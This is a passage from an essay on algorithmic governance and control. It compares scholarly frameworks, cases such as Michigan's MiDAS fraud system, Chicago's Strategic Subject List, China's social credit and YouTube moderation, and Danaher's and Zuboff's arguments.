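Deleuze, Rouvroy and Berns wrote about whole societies, but lawyers and political scientists who study individual systems, such as a benefits office's fraud score, more often use the terms "algorithmic governance" and "algorithmic regulation". The terms differ on whether a system needs a purpose to qualify. When a system goes badly wrong, people may therefore disagree about whether it was controlling anyone or only making mistakes about them.

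### Governance, regulation and control

In *Algorithmic governance*, Christian Katzenbach and Lena Ulbricht define governance as coordination between actors based on rules. The rules must be stable enough for people to know what to expect, but nobody needs to have intended the result. Algorithmic governance is social ordering of this kind that relies on complex computer procedures. The term doesn't assume that the state, or anyone in particular, is in charge.

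Katzenbach and Ulbricht sort systems by whether outsiders can see how they work and whether a person makes or approves the decision.

| | A person decides | Software decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | "Autonomy-friendly" | "Licensed" |
| Not transparent | "Trust-based" | "Out-of-control" |

Most police software that predicts crime has been classed as trust-based, since officers make the final decision but no system's code and data are public. The label can depend on whose access to the system is considered. Police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia developed their own software, so it is transparent to them but not to residents. A system can also move to another group if officers lack the time or confidence to overrule its recommendations, because the software is then in effect deciding alone.

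Algorithmic regulation is a narrower idea. *Algorithmic regulation* (Yeung, 2018) uses the term for decision-making systems that manage risk or change behaviour by continuously collecting data and adjusting their own operation to reach a preset goal. They follow the three-stage feedback cycle of cybernetics: setting a standard, gathering information about what people do, and acting on those who depart from it.

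Each stage has two versions, which makes eight forms of algorithmic regulation. The standard can be fixed or can adapt, the information can describe the past or predict the future, and the software can act by itself or recommend an action to a person. Mjam's limit on refused orders is fixed, applies to past behaviour and is enforced automatically. The Chinese delivery apps that shorten their time limits as riders speed up differ only in that their standard adapts.

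Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, see no clear difference between the two terms and think that scholars often choose the one their discipline uses. They prefer "regulation" partly because of the public management slogan that modern governments should "steer" and leave the "rowing" to others. They argue that systems that impose rules on people without negotiating are "rowing".

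### Uber as a regulator

Florian Eyert, Florian Irgmaier and Ulbricht applied Yeung's cycle to Uber in *Extending the framework of algorithmic regulation*, published online in 2020 and in a journal issue in 2022. They renamed the cycle's stages representation, direction and intervention. "Representation" replaces "information-gathering" because somebody has to choose which facts about a driver count.

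An earlier version of their argument, in the conference volume *Critical Issues in Science, Technology and Society Studies* (2018), gives examples of the other two stages. Uber suggests a route without telling the driver why. It might be the shortest one, or the one on which the most people will see an Uber car. When drivers try to log off, the app may display "Are you sure you want to go offline?" with a notice of high demand nearby. This exploits loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing money more than failing to gain it. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Control and coordination through algorithms* (2020), the Uber study found that software makes it easier to combine several such ways of influencing people.

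Uber drivers have found many ways around the app, from gaming cancellation fees to working for Lyft at the same time. Ulbricht and Yeung therefore overstate the app's control when they summarise the study as showing that disobedience is almost impossible because the app measures compliance so closely and can always exclude drivers.

Yeung's cycle resembles Edwards's account of workplace control. Setting a standard is similar to direction, gathering information to evaluation, and changing behaviour to discipline. The main difference is what the terms "control" and "regulation" lead researchers to look for. Labour process theorists who write about "control" assume two sides with different interests, so they look for resistance and ask who gains. "Regulation" sounds more neutral and can make Uber's pursuit of revenue seem like a traffic authority's pursuit of safety.

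The term "regulation" is also useful because its definition requires a goal, so a researcher has to find out what the goal is, whether the system achieves it, and who had the right to set it. These are often the most important questions for a public agency.

### Michigan's unemployment claims

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a $47 million system called MiDAS to find fraudulent claims and rule on them automatically. The state wanted to work more efficiently, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to a policy explainer from the University of Michigan (2024).

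According to judges in the lawsuits that followed, the software compared what claimants and their employers had reported, and sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. For example, a woman might earn $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other seven. Spreading her $6,000 over 13 weeks gives about $462 a week, so she appears to have earned money in every week she claimed benefits.

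The system then sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account that former claimants had stopped checking, and gave her ten days to answer. If she didn't reply, it could find her guilty of fraud, and the penalty could be four times the disputed amount, plus interest. MiDAS also looked back six years, so some of the claims it examined dated from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

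Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment claims system, produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and that an initial state review found 93% of them were wrong. According to InsuranceNewsNet, however, the 93% applied to findings that no human had reviewed. The state auditor found that fraud was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), but this is weaker evidence about the whole system because innocent people are more likely to appeal.

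The most complete figures come from a later state review, which the journalist Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. MiDAS made 40,195 fraud findings on its own, and 85% of them were wrong. A person played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false.

The state took people's wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). Many could not appeal in time because the agency had not properly notified them of the fraud accusation. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

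About 8,100 people were eligible, because the settlement covered only those who had lost wages or other assets on or after 9 March 2015, according to the AI Incident Database. The settlement averages roughly $2,500 per eligible person before legal fees. An earlier settlement in 2017 required the agency to notify people of an accusation and give them time to respond.

### A police list in Chicago

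In 2013 the Chicago Police Department tried to predict who would be involved in gun violence. It drew up a Strategic Subject List of 426 people, chosen mainly because they had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim. Police commanders received the names and were supposed to intervene before anyone got hurt.

Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). They found no effect on the city's homicide trend. People on the list were no more or less likely than similar people not on it to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

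The evaluators suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment, so the two groups may have differed in ways the data didn't capture, but it is still decent evidence that the pilot did not protect the people on the list. The department had given commanders little guidance on what to do with the names, so the study is a better test of the whole programme than of the predictions, and even an accurate list could fail in the same way. The department later scored nearly 400,000 people with a revised model, and abandoned the programme in 2019.

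*Algorithmic governance* cites research from other places in which police officers had a different complaint, that software left them too little discretion over where to patrol. The software controlled these officers, regardless of its effect on crime.

### China's social credit system

Jeremy Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law who translates documents on China's social credit system, has spent years pointing out that the system does not give every citizen a single national score. In the popular image, artificial intelligence computes such a score from camera footage, purchases and friendships.

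China's 2014 plan for its social credit system covered honesty in public administration, business, social life and the courts. Under the plan, agencies built a patchwork of records and blacklists, many of them about companies that break rules on matters such as food safety or tax. The best-known list of individuals belongs to the Supreme People's Court and names people who have not complied with a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt. They can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains until they comply.

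This list is large. According to official figures, by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million to buy high-speed rail tickets. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how many people the ban affected. Officials also said that about 3.5 million people had met their obligations under this pressure. Nobody outside the government can easily check that, and some of those people would have paid anyway.

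Some cities experimented with scoring residents. In Rongcheng, on China's east coast, residents started with 1,000 points. A traffic ticket cost five points, and a city-level award, for heroism for example, added thirty. Officials added and deducted points according to a published table of deeds. Foreign reports often confused these pilots with Sesame Credit, a commercial score from the payments company Ant, which some users could use to get perks such as renting without a deposit.

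Boers, Grimme and colleagues (2026), in *Social control through data science systems*, use social credit, predictive policing and automated video surveillance to illustrate a trend towards total control. They argue that social control has to be selective to work. If the police caught every offence, they would stigmatise a huge number of people and exhaust their own resources, and nobody would have any freedom to misbehave. This is a good argument against social credit as it is popularly imagined, but the system that officials have documented is far from total. Its strongest sanction depends on ticket offices checking a list of names. China's extensive police surveillance is a separate system, and a more serious threat to dissidents than being refused a train ticket.

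### Viewers and creators on YouTube

Platforms make automated decisions about their users on a larger scale than most governments do. In *The Invisible Hand*, Möhlmann and Henfridsson (2021) concluded that YouTube controls viewers and creators in different ways. They interviewed 24 creators, 26 viewers, and 14 executives and outside specialists such as marketers and coaches, and analysed 2,917 user comments and 35 press releases.

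YouTube records what viewers watch and for how long, predicts what they will want next, and recommends it. The recommendations affect their tastes, and their later viewing produces more data of the same kind. This data also helps advertisers. An executive gave the example of someone who watches car videos for a month and visits the BMW and Audi websites. YouTube can infer that he is about to buy a car and show him an advertisement at the right moment.

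YouTube tracks measures such as how many people click on a creator's videos, how long they watch and whether they come back. It removes videos that break its rules and less often recommends "borderline" ones, such as those claiming that the earth is flat. It can also demonetise a video, so the creator earns no advertising income from it. One creator lost advertising on a video about CBD oil, a cannabis extract, and said that videos about depression and suicide lost it too. Creators often learned about a new policy from each other, after their income had already dropped.

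YouTube can reduce creators' income without demonetising their videos. Hödl and Myrach (2023), in *Content Creators Between Platform Control and User Autonomy*, point out that advertising income depends on views, and views depend heavily on how widely the platform distributes a video. Copyright holders can also affect creators' income through YouTube's Content ID system, which compares uploads with a database of registered works. When it finds a match, the system follows the rights holder's choice to block the video, take its advertising income or leave it alone, usually with no person involved.

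The evidence that YouTube controls creators is fairly strong, because it announces many of its policies and creators change their videos to avoid losing money. The evidence about viewers is weaker. Möhlmann and Henfridsson found the comments by searching for videos with terms such as "nudging", and people who comment on those videos probably already suspect manipulation. The study didn't measure whether recommendations changed what anyone watched or bought, and its suggestion that they probably affect how people vote is a guess.

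In *Algorithmic Stakeholder Governance on Content Platforms* (Möhlmann, Gregory and Henfridsson, 2025), written with Robert Gregory, the researchers moved away from "centralized control" and treated users as active participants. They used almost the same evidence (66 interviews, nearly 3,000 posts and 35 press releases), according to the University of Miami's *Behind the feed* (2026). This time they paid more attention to users who flag videos or ask for a human to review a decision. They contrasted these users with those who scroll passively and go along with the platform's norms without noticing, which they call "unreflective endorsing".

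"Governance" and "control" can both be accurate descriptions of YouTube's moderation. "Governance" better describes who takes part, because someone who flags a video helps to train the system and may get the video removed. But "control" better describes who has the last word, since YouTube still decides what counts as a violation and a creator who loses an appeal has no vote on the policy.

### Danaher's argument

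People can stop using YouTube, but they can't opt out of a state that accuses them of fraud. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher therefore asks whether public decisions that rely heavily on software can be legitimate. He borrows "algocracy" from Aneesh but uses it for systems that structure how people take part in decisions and how much of those decisions they can understand.

Danaher sets aside worries about privacy. He calls these the "hiddenness" concern, and thinks that they have crowded out the problem of opacity. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

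1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces both participation and understanding.
3. Growing reliance on such systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise depends on an account of legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to coerce people. Some philosophers judge a procedure only by its results. Danaher objects that this could justify torturing witnesses if it produced accurate verdicts. Others consider only the procedure itself, but this could justify terrible results as long as everyone had a say. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both the procedure and its results.

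Danaher also borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, who considered "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund argued that making better decisions is not enough to justify authority, which also needs reasons that those living under it can understand and accept. Danaher applies this argument to software.

He thinks citizens need to know more than roughly what a system is for. For example, if a tax agency says its software picks out likely tax evaders, taxpayers should be able to examine and criticise the factors the software relies on, though they don't need to read the code.

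Danaher bases the second premise on familiar causes of opacity: secrecy, machine learning and software built on top of older software. He illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse where software puts each product wherever there is room. Workers know why the company does this, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. The example shows how people come to depend on a system, but it is less helpful about legitimacy because nobody has a right to vote on how Amazon stores its products.

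Danaher concludes that there is a threat, but he doesn't claim that every automated decision is illegitimate. Software can help an understaffed tax agency catch evaders, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that it can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher accepts that such benefits may sometimes be worth some loss of understanding, though he notes that programmers can build their own biases into the software.

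### How ordinary bureaucracy compares

Very few people understand everything behind a decision about their taxes or a planning application, even when no computer is involved. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) makes a related point using the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a process is opaque to a person who can't know all the steps that matter to its result. Governments set up bureaucracies partly because a ruler can't be everywhere at once. Bureaucracies help with that problem but create new opacity, which takes more specialists to manage.

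If Danaher's first premise requires every affected person to understand a decision in detail, most modern government does not meet that requirement. Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts, but he considers this a compromise, not something to cherish, and worries that the gap between experts and everyone else will grow. His reply is reasonable, but it means that whether a system threatens legitimacy would depend on how well people could understand and contest the decisions it replaced.

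Michigan's MiDAS system spread claimants' earnings across a quarter, a calculation so simple that an ordinary claimant could have spotted the error if she had been shown it. A clerk could have made the same mistake, but not tens of thousands of times in two years. The system hardly fits the part of Danaher's premise about decisions too complex for people to understand, but it fits the part about participation very well, because people lost money before they had a real chance to respond.

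Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that Danaher oversimplifies, and that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of the government's obligations to them. This seems right about Michigan, where people lost the chance to appeal because the agency failed to notify them. Volkov adds that these obligations don't seem to bind an algorithm in the way they bind a government, so critics need a new argument against rule by algorithm itself. In Michigan, though, the agency was still bound by them, whatever software it used.

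*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) finds that critiques of automated decisions often invoke "legitimacy" without engaging with political philosophy's work on the concept. An agency can have the right to investigate fraud and still do so illegitimately.

### Human review

The obvious remedy is to have a person check the software's decisions, and European law already partly provides for this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, they can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

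The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an organisation could have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The Platform Work Directive closes the gap, but only for labour platforms.

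Danaher doubts that review is enough, because a reviewer can't check output that nobody can interpret. If only specialists can interpret it, citizens and judges have to trust them, which brings back rule by those who know best. Ulbricht and Yeung also report an argument by the computer scientist Reuben Binns that software may treat like cases alike but can't by itself do justice to the individual case, and that simply adding a person to the process doesn't guarantee this either.

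Michigan's figures give some support to both sides. Findings of fraud were wrong 44% of the time when a person had been involved, and 85% of the time otherwise. This isn't a fair test, because the cases that reached a person may have been different to begin with. Still, 44% is a very high error rate. An official who receives a file already marked as suspicious may look for reasons to agree, and the agency's staff were working with the same misleading figures.

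A reviewer therefore needs the underlying data, enough time and the power to overturn the result, which the Amazon managers in the Indian study said they lacked. A review held after the state has seized someone's wages may come too late for them to pay that month's rent. Agencies could publish how often reviewers overturn the software's decisions. If reviewers almost never do, either the software is very accurate or the review is a formality, and checking a random sample of cases from scratch would show which.

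Danaher also considered giving each citizen a personal AI assistant that could explain the systems affecting them. In 2016 he thought companies would build the assistants, so people would only be deferring to a different expert. Such assistants now exist, and one could probably have told a claimant in Michigan why the agency was wrong to spread her earnings, but only if it had been told that the agency had done so.

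### Control or a bad judgement

A judgement about someone doesn't always control them. An accusation from MiDAS over a claim from 2007 could not change what the person had done years earlier. The system made a finding, usually a false one, and imposed a punishment. If the agency only wanted to recover money it thought it had lost, this was an error-prone judgement with terrible consequences rather than control.

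But punishing some people can also influence others. The share of jobless people in Michigan who received benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019. Steve Gray, who exposed the false accusations as an advocate for claimants and later ran the agency, said the drop "was baked into the system", according to Bridge Michigan. If the state designed the system to discourage people from claiming benefits, the false accusations served that purpose, and "control" is the right word.

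The evidence doesn't settle this. Lawmakers had restricted eligibility two years before MiDAS started, which could explain much of the fall. Gray was also describing his predecessors' intentions, not his own. The case for control would be much stronger if records showed that officials had tracked the number of claims and adjusted the software to reduce it, as Yeung's cycle requires.

The Chinese court's list is a clearer case of control. Its goal is to make people comply with judgments, and a person can end the restriction by complying. YouTube's demonetisation also counts as control, because it gives creators a reason to avoid certain subjects and YouTube knows that. Chicago's list was an attempt at control that seems to have failed. An attempt is enough to meet the usual definition of organisational control, but it doesn't show that the police controlled the people on the list.

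Systems that flag people for closer scrutiny are harder to classify. Ulbricht and Yeung discuss research by Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede on security systems that do this by searching passenger and bank-transfer records. A traveller who gets extra questions at the border has not formally been punished, but she may well experience the questions as punishment and start avoiding whatever she thinks caused them. The agency may not have wanted that, or even know about it. By contrast, the United Nations' online maps of smoke haze and cyclones gather data continuously but make no decision or recommendation about anyone.

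A system can control people whether or not it is accurate, and inaccuracy and control need different remedies. False accusations call for better data, proper notice and appeals that people can win. Control also raises the question of whether the goal and the penalty are acceptable. Even if the Chinese court removed every mistaken name from its list, people could still object to banning debtors from fast trains.

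## How algorithmic control differs from surveillance capitalism

YouTube uses its viewers' data both to steer what they watch next and to earn money from advertising. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, described an economic order in which companies turn data on people's behaviour into predictions and sell those predictions. She also argued that these companies end up controlling the people they watch. If she is right, surveillance capitalism and algorithmic control are hard to tell apart in practice.

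### From search logs to predictions

In its early years Google recorded what people searched for and which results they clicked on, and used this data to improve its search engine. Zuboff does not object to this, because users got the value of their data back as a better service. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and Google began using the data to predict which adverts a person would click on. Zuboff calls data beyond what a company needs to improve its service "behavioural surplus". Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

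Software uses the surplus to predict what people will do. Google sells these predictions to advertisers, who pay for the chance to reach people likely to respond. Zuboff calls this trade a market in "behavioural futures".

Suppose an advertiser pays Google $1 for each click. If 1% of people click on an advert shown at random, showing it a thousand times earns $10. If Google can pick out people with a 3% chance of clicking, it earns $30. The company therefore has a reason to collect more data, and more kinds of data, from phones, cars and homes. Zuboff argues that it eventually finds the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. If showing the advert when people are tired or excited raises the rate to 4%, Google earns another $10 without knowing anything new about them.

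One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around looking for virtual creatures. Restaurants and shops paid to have the game bring players to their doors, while the players thought they were hunting creatures.

### Instrumentarian power and the smart machine

Zuboff calls the resulting ability to shape behaviour "instrumentarian power". A company with this power uses a network of connected devices to record what people do and influence what they do next, for its customers' benefit. She contrasts it with totalitarian power, which used violence and demanded belief. Companies with instrumentarian power don't mind what anyone believes, as long as people act in ways the companies can record and sell. Zuboff traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who considered free will an illusion and hoped to shape behaviour through planned conditioning. Instrumentarian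 power, like Deleuze's modulation, works by continuous adjustment, but Zuboff ties it to a particular source of revenue.

Zuboff's first book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), was about work. *The Surveillance Business*, Lucas's essay on her career, describes it as a study of a handful of American companies that were introducing computers. Zuboff noticed that the computers both automated tasks and produced a record of the work. She called this record an "electronic text" and coined the verb "informate" for the process of producing it. Managers could keep the text to themselves and use it to watch their staff, or share it so that workers understood the whole process better.

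The 1988 book is therefore much closer than the 2019 one to the workplace sense of algorithmic control. It concerns managers' authority over workers and who may read the records. The people observed in the later book are mostly users, and their records matter because others will pay for what they reveal.

### Earning money and steering people

In surveillance capitalism, a company makes money by collecting data on people's behaviour and using it to make predictions, which it sells or uses to make something else it sells more valuable, such as advertising space. Algorithmic control is the use of software to steer people's behaviour, whether or not anyone makes money from it. Either can occur without the other. To identify surveillance capitalism, a researcher has to find out who pays the company and for what, whereas identifying algorithmic control requires finding out whose behaviour the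 software influences and how.

Targeted advertising is the standard example of surveillance capitalism. *Cookies, Pixels and Fingerprints*, in the London Review of Books, describes automated exchanges where algorithms bid against each other to show someone an advert. This is less clearly a case of control. It loosely fits the societal sense of the term, because advertisers want to change what people buy and software decides what each person sees. But people lose nothing by ignoring an advert, and an advert doesn't steer someone who was already going to buy the product.

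A delivery app can practise algorithmic control over its couriers without practising surveillance capitalism. It tracks them closely, but it uses the data itself, to assign orders and set pay, and earns its money from deliveries. Even if it predicted the lowest fee each courier would accept, it would profit from using that prediction, not from selling it. If the same app also sold restaurants advertising aimed at hungry customers, it would be practising surveillance capitalism on the customers and algorithmic control on the couriers.

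A state's risk score for benefit claimants may control people, but it isn't surveillance capitalism. Michigan hoped its fraud software would raise revenue, but the money came from penalties, not from selling predictions. Zuboff has trouble classifying cases like this. Lucas points out that she treats China's social credit system both as the logical conclusion of surveillance capitalism and as something separate, because its aims are social rather than commercial. This difficulty disappears if a state can use algorithmic control without being any kind of capitalist. Surveillance capitalism and algorithmic control can still work together. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, notes that American police forces obtain location data that phone apps have gathered and private companies have combined. The companies sell the data, and the police may use it to steer people's behavior.

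The fourth case is a device maker that sells usage data but does not steer its users. *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, in The Nation, reports that some Roomba robot vacuum cleaners map their owners' floor plans and that the head of the insurer Allstate has said he hopes to sell data on how people drive. A vacuum maker that sold its maps to a furniture chain would make money from surveillance without giving the owner any instruction, reward or penalty. Strictly, it would be a supplier to surveillance capitalism, because it would sell the raw material for predictions rather than the predictions themselves. An insurer that sold driving records would be in the same position. If it also raised the premiums of customers who braked hard, it would start to control how they drove.

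The distinction also matters for lawmakers, because a ban on selling behavioural predictions would upend Google's business but would not change the courier's countdown.

### Can companies change behaviour at scale?

Zuboff's argument that surveillance capitalism leads to control depends on how well companies can change what people do, which sales figures alone can't show. Suppose software picks 1,000 people who seem likely to buy running shoes and shows them an advert, and 30 of them buy a pair. If 28 out of a similar 1,000 people who never saw the advert also bought shoes, the advert changed the behaviour of only two people. The software predicted well, but the advert gave the company very little control over what people bought. To distinguish prediction from control, researchers have to choose at random who sees the advert.

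Zuboff's 2022 article relies partly on two such experiments by Facebook. In the first, Bond and colleagues (2012) showed about 60 million American users a message on the day of the 2010 midterm elections, with a button to report that they had voted and pictures of friends who had pressed it. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among these users than among those who saw no message. In the second, Kramer and colleagues (2014) hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 people for a week. Those who saw fewer positive posts then wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand.

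These effects are tiny for any one person, but Zuboff has a point about scale, because 0.39% of 60 million people is about 234,000. That is more than enough to decide a close election if the message reached only one side's supporters. Her description of the experiments as using "subliminal cues" is misleading for the first, though, since the voting message was in plain view at the top of the feed.

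A more recent experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), found larger effects. It randomly assigned X users to either the platform's algorithmic feed, which chooses posts for them, or a chronological one. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in 2023 and included 4,965 active US users, according to Nature Asia. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

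Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* explains that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Switching it on also didn't change which party people identified with. A change of around five points in seven weeks is substantial, but it means roughly one person in twenty gave a different answer. It also doesn't show that X intended the change or that any advertiser paid for it.

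The asymmetry helps explain some earlier results. In large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, researchers gave people chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts or less content from like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarisation. If an algorithm's influence persists after it is removed, removing it for a few months may reveal little about the effect it had.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different feed algorithms could make people less hostile to the opposing political party. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Some saw more posts showing curiosity or compassion, for example, and others saw extra news. On average, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one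 shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The gap has been widening by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction was equal to about two and a half years of growth. However, the effect on a broader index of polarisation was only 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

The extension worked only on computers, so people's phones still showed the usual feeds, which probably weakened the effect. People spent about 19 seconds more per day on X and 22 seconds less on Facebook. The result for X counts against the idea that a company has to stir up hostility to keep people's attention.

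Experiments on individuals may also miss changes in the network as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that a chronological feed consistently made the debate less segregated, although the experiment on X had found no change in how individuals felt about the other party.

The evidence on advertising is thinner. Stray and colleagues report that researchers who removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds found no effect on political attitudes. This counts against the more dramatic claims about targeted campaigns, but it is weak evidence on whether commercial adverts work, because political opinions are probably harder to change than brand preferences.

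Zuboff's best evidence may come from people who post rather than people who scroll. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that drew comments and emotional reactions. She reports that Polish political parties complained that the change had led them to publish far more negative content, and that threats and insults on Spanish pages about politics rose by 43%. This evidence isn't experimental, and politics may have been getting nastier anyway. But parties, like YouTube creators, need their posts to reach people, so the new scoring plausibly changed what they wrote. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, also turned down a proposal to limit heavily reshared posts because he worried it would reduce engagement. Facebook probably didn't set out to make politics nastier, but a company that knowingly keeps the cause of a side effect bears more responsibility than it would for an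 accident.

The experiments show that feeds can influence people, sometimes in directions nobody chose, but they do not support Zuboff's claim that Zuckerberg can reinforce or extinguish the attitudes of billions of people "at will".

### Objections and replies

The South African historian Breckenridge, in his review *Capitalism without Surveillance?*, calls Zuboff's arguments "colossal claims that probably cannot be demonstrated". He sees no real evidence that companies such as Amazon run a secondary market in predictions about their users, and thinks she greatly overstates what machine learning can do outside advertising. Much of her evidence for a wider shift comes from public announcements by executives, who have products to sell. Zygmuntowski, in *Surveil and Control*, adds that accusing a technology company of mind control is excellent marketing for it. Chun made a similar complaint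 about theorists of control.

The London Review of Books article identifies the markets Zuboff had in mind as advertising exchanges, where the price of showing someone an ad depends on what software expects that person to do. But these exchanges mostly sell a moment of someone's attention. Buyers don't get a guaranteed purchase, or a contract they can trade as investors trade oil futures, so "behavioural futures" is better understood as a metaphor.

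Breckenridge also doubts that any of this is new. American credit bureaus were tracking people's debts long before Google existed, and lending for cars in the 1920s spread the practice across the economy. Landlords, employers and lenders in the United States now use credit scores, and a low score can keep someone from getting a home. Zuboff could reply that Google was the first to collect such data from nearly everything people do online, which is a large difference in scale. But the history of credit surveillance undermines her contrast between surveillance capitalism and the kinder capitalism of Henry Ford, whose company also came to rely on such surveillance to sell cars.

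Lucas objects to the idea of a surplus because data isn't used up. The same search record can both improve results and target adverts, so necessary data can't be separated from surplus data. This objection seems right. The theory still works if "surplus" means a use of data, selling predictions to outsiders, rather than an amount. But then it is harder to say that companies have taken something extra from people.

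Lucas also thinks that advertising limits how far surveillance companies can dominate the economy. Adverts are a cost to the businesses that buy them, and shoppers have only so much money. If Google could guarantee that a family would spend its last $100 on shoes, it could no longer sell a toy company a good chance at the same $100, so perfect control of shoppers would be worth less to Google than it sounds. Lucas is more worried about governments, which gathered information on people long before the internet and which people can't walk away from as they can from a shop. Zuboff's 2022 article addresses part of this concern with examples of police buying data.

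The review in The Nation objects that Zuboff neglects labour. She spends much more time on shoppers and homes than on workers and offices, and writes as if the fight for decent wages ended a century ago. The reviewer's counterexample is Go365, a wellness programme that required teachers in West Virginia to download an app that tracked their health. Those who didn't earn 3,000 points in a year faced a $25 monthly fee and a higher insurance deductible. Anger about the app helped start the teachers' successful strike in 2018. Go365 was a form of algorithmic control that an employer imposed for reasons that had little to do with selling adverts.

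Zuboff's 1988 book is a partial defence against the charge that she neglects labour, since it discusses surveillance at work at length, including how workers gamed and sabotaged the systems that monitored them. But her later book leaves out what she had learned about workers' resistance. Zygmuntowski thinks the neglect goes deeper, because she treats data as a raw material that companies mine from people, when people make it through their own activity. He sees surveillance as a means to algorithmic management, which lets companies control workers and protect profits. He thinks platform workers are the people companies are really trying to automate.

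### Robbery or sale

Zuboff often writes as if companies steal people's data, but *Surveillance Capitalism*, an essay by the philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh, argues that users sell it. Marx thought that workers sell their labour because they need wages to live, and that the sale can be voluntary and still exploit them. Venkatesh argues that people similarly need platforms to keep up with friends and find jobs, and that in exchange for access they give the company data worth more to it than the access costs to provide.

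Zuboff's side can reasonably answer that someone who messages a friend wants to talk to the friend, and the data is a by-product, whereas a weaver makes cloth to be paid. Venkatesh replies that the bargain comes earlier, when a person opens an account and accepts tracking as a condition of using the service. He thinks most users know they are making some kind of trade, even if they don't know the details.

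The disagreement affects what laws could achieve. If companies are robbing people, strong privacy rights should stop them. But if people are selling because they have few alternatives, they will click "agree" under almost any privacy law, as Venkatesh admits he does himself. He considers other remedies, such as letting people refuse tracking without losing the service, organising users into unions, or putting platforms under democratic control. His argument fits research on app work, which has found that a platform's power depends heavily on how much people need it.

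But the idea of a sale fits some data much better than others. Facebook has used its "Like" button to track people on other websites, where they had no reason to think they were trading with Facebook. The most valuable predictions about a person often come from comparing her with millions of others, so she can't withhold them by guarding her own data, and she can't know what she is selling. Venkatesh accepts that some data collection is closer to robbery, but argues that exploitation would continue without it. He is probably right about people who depend on a platform, while Zuboff's account better describes people whom companies track without any agreement.
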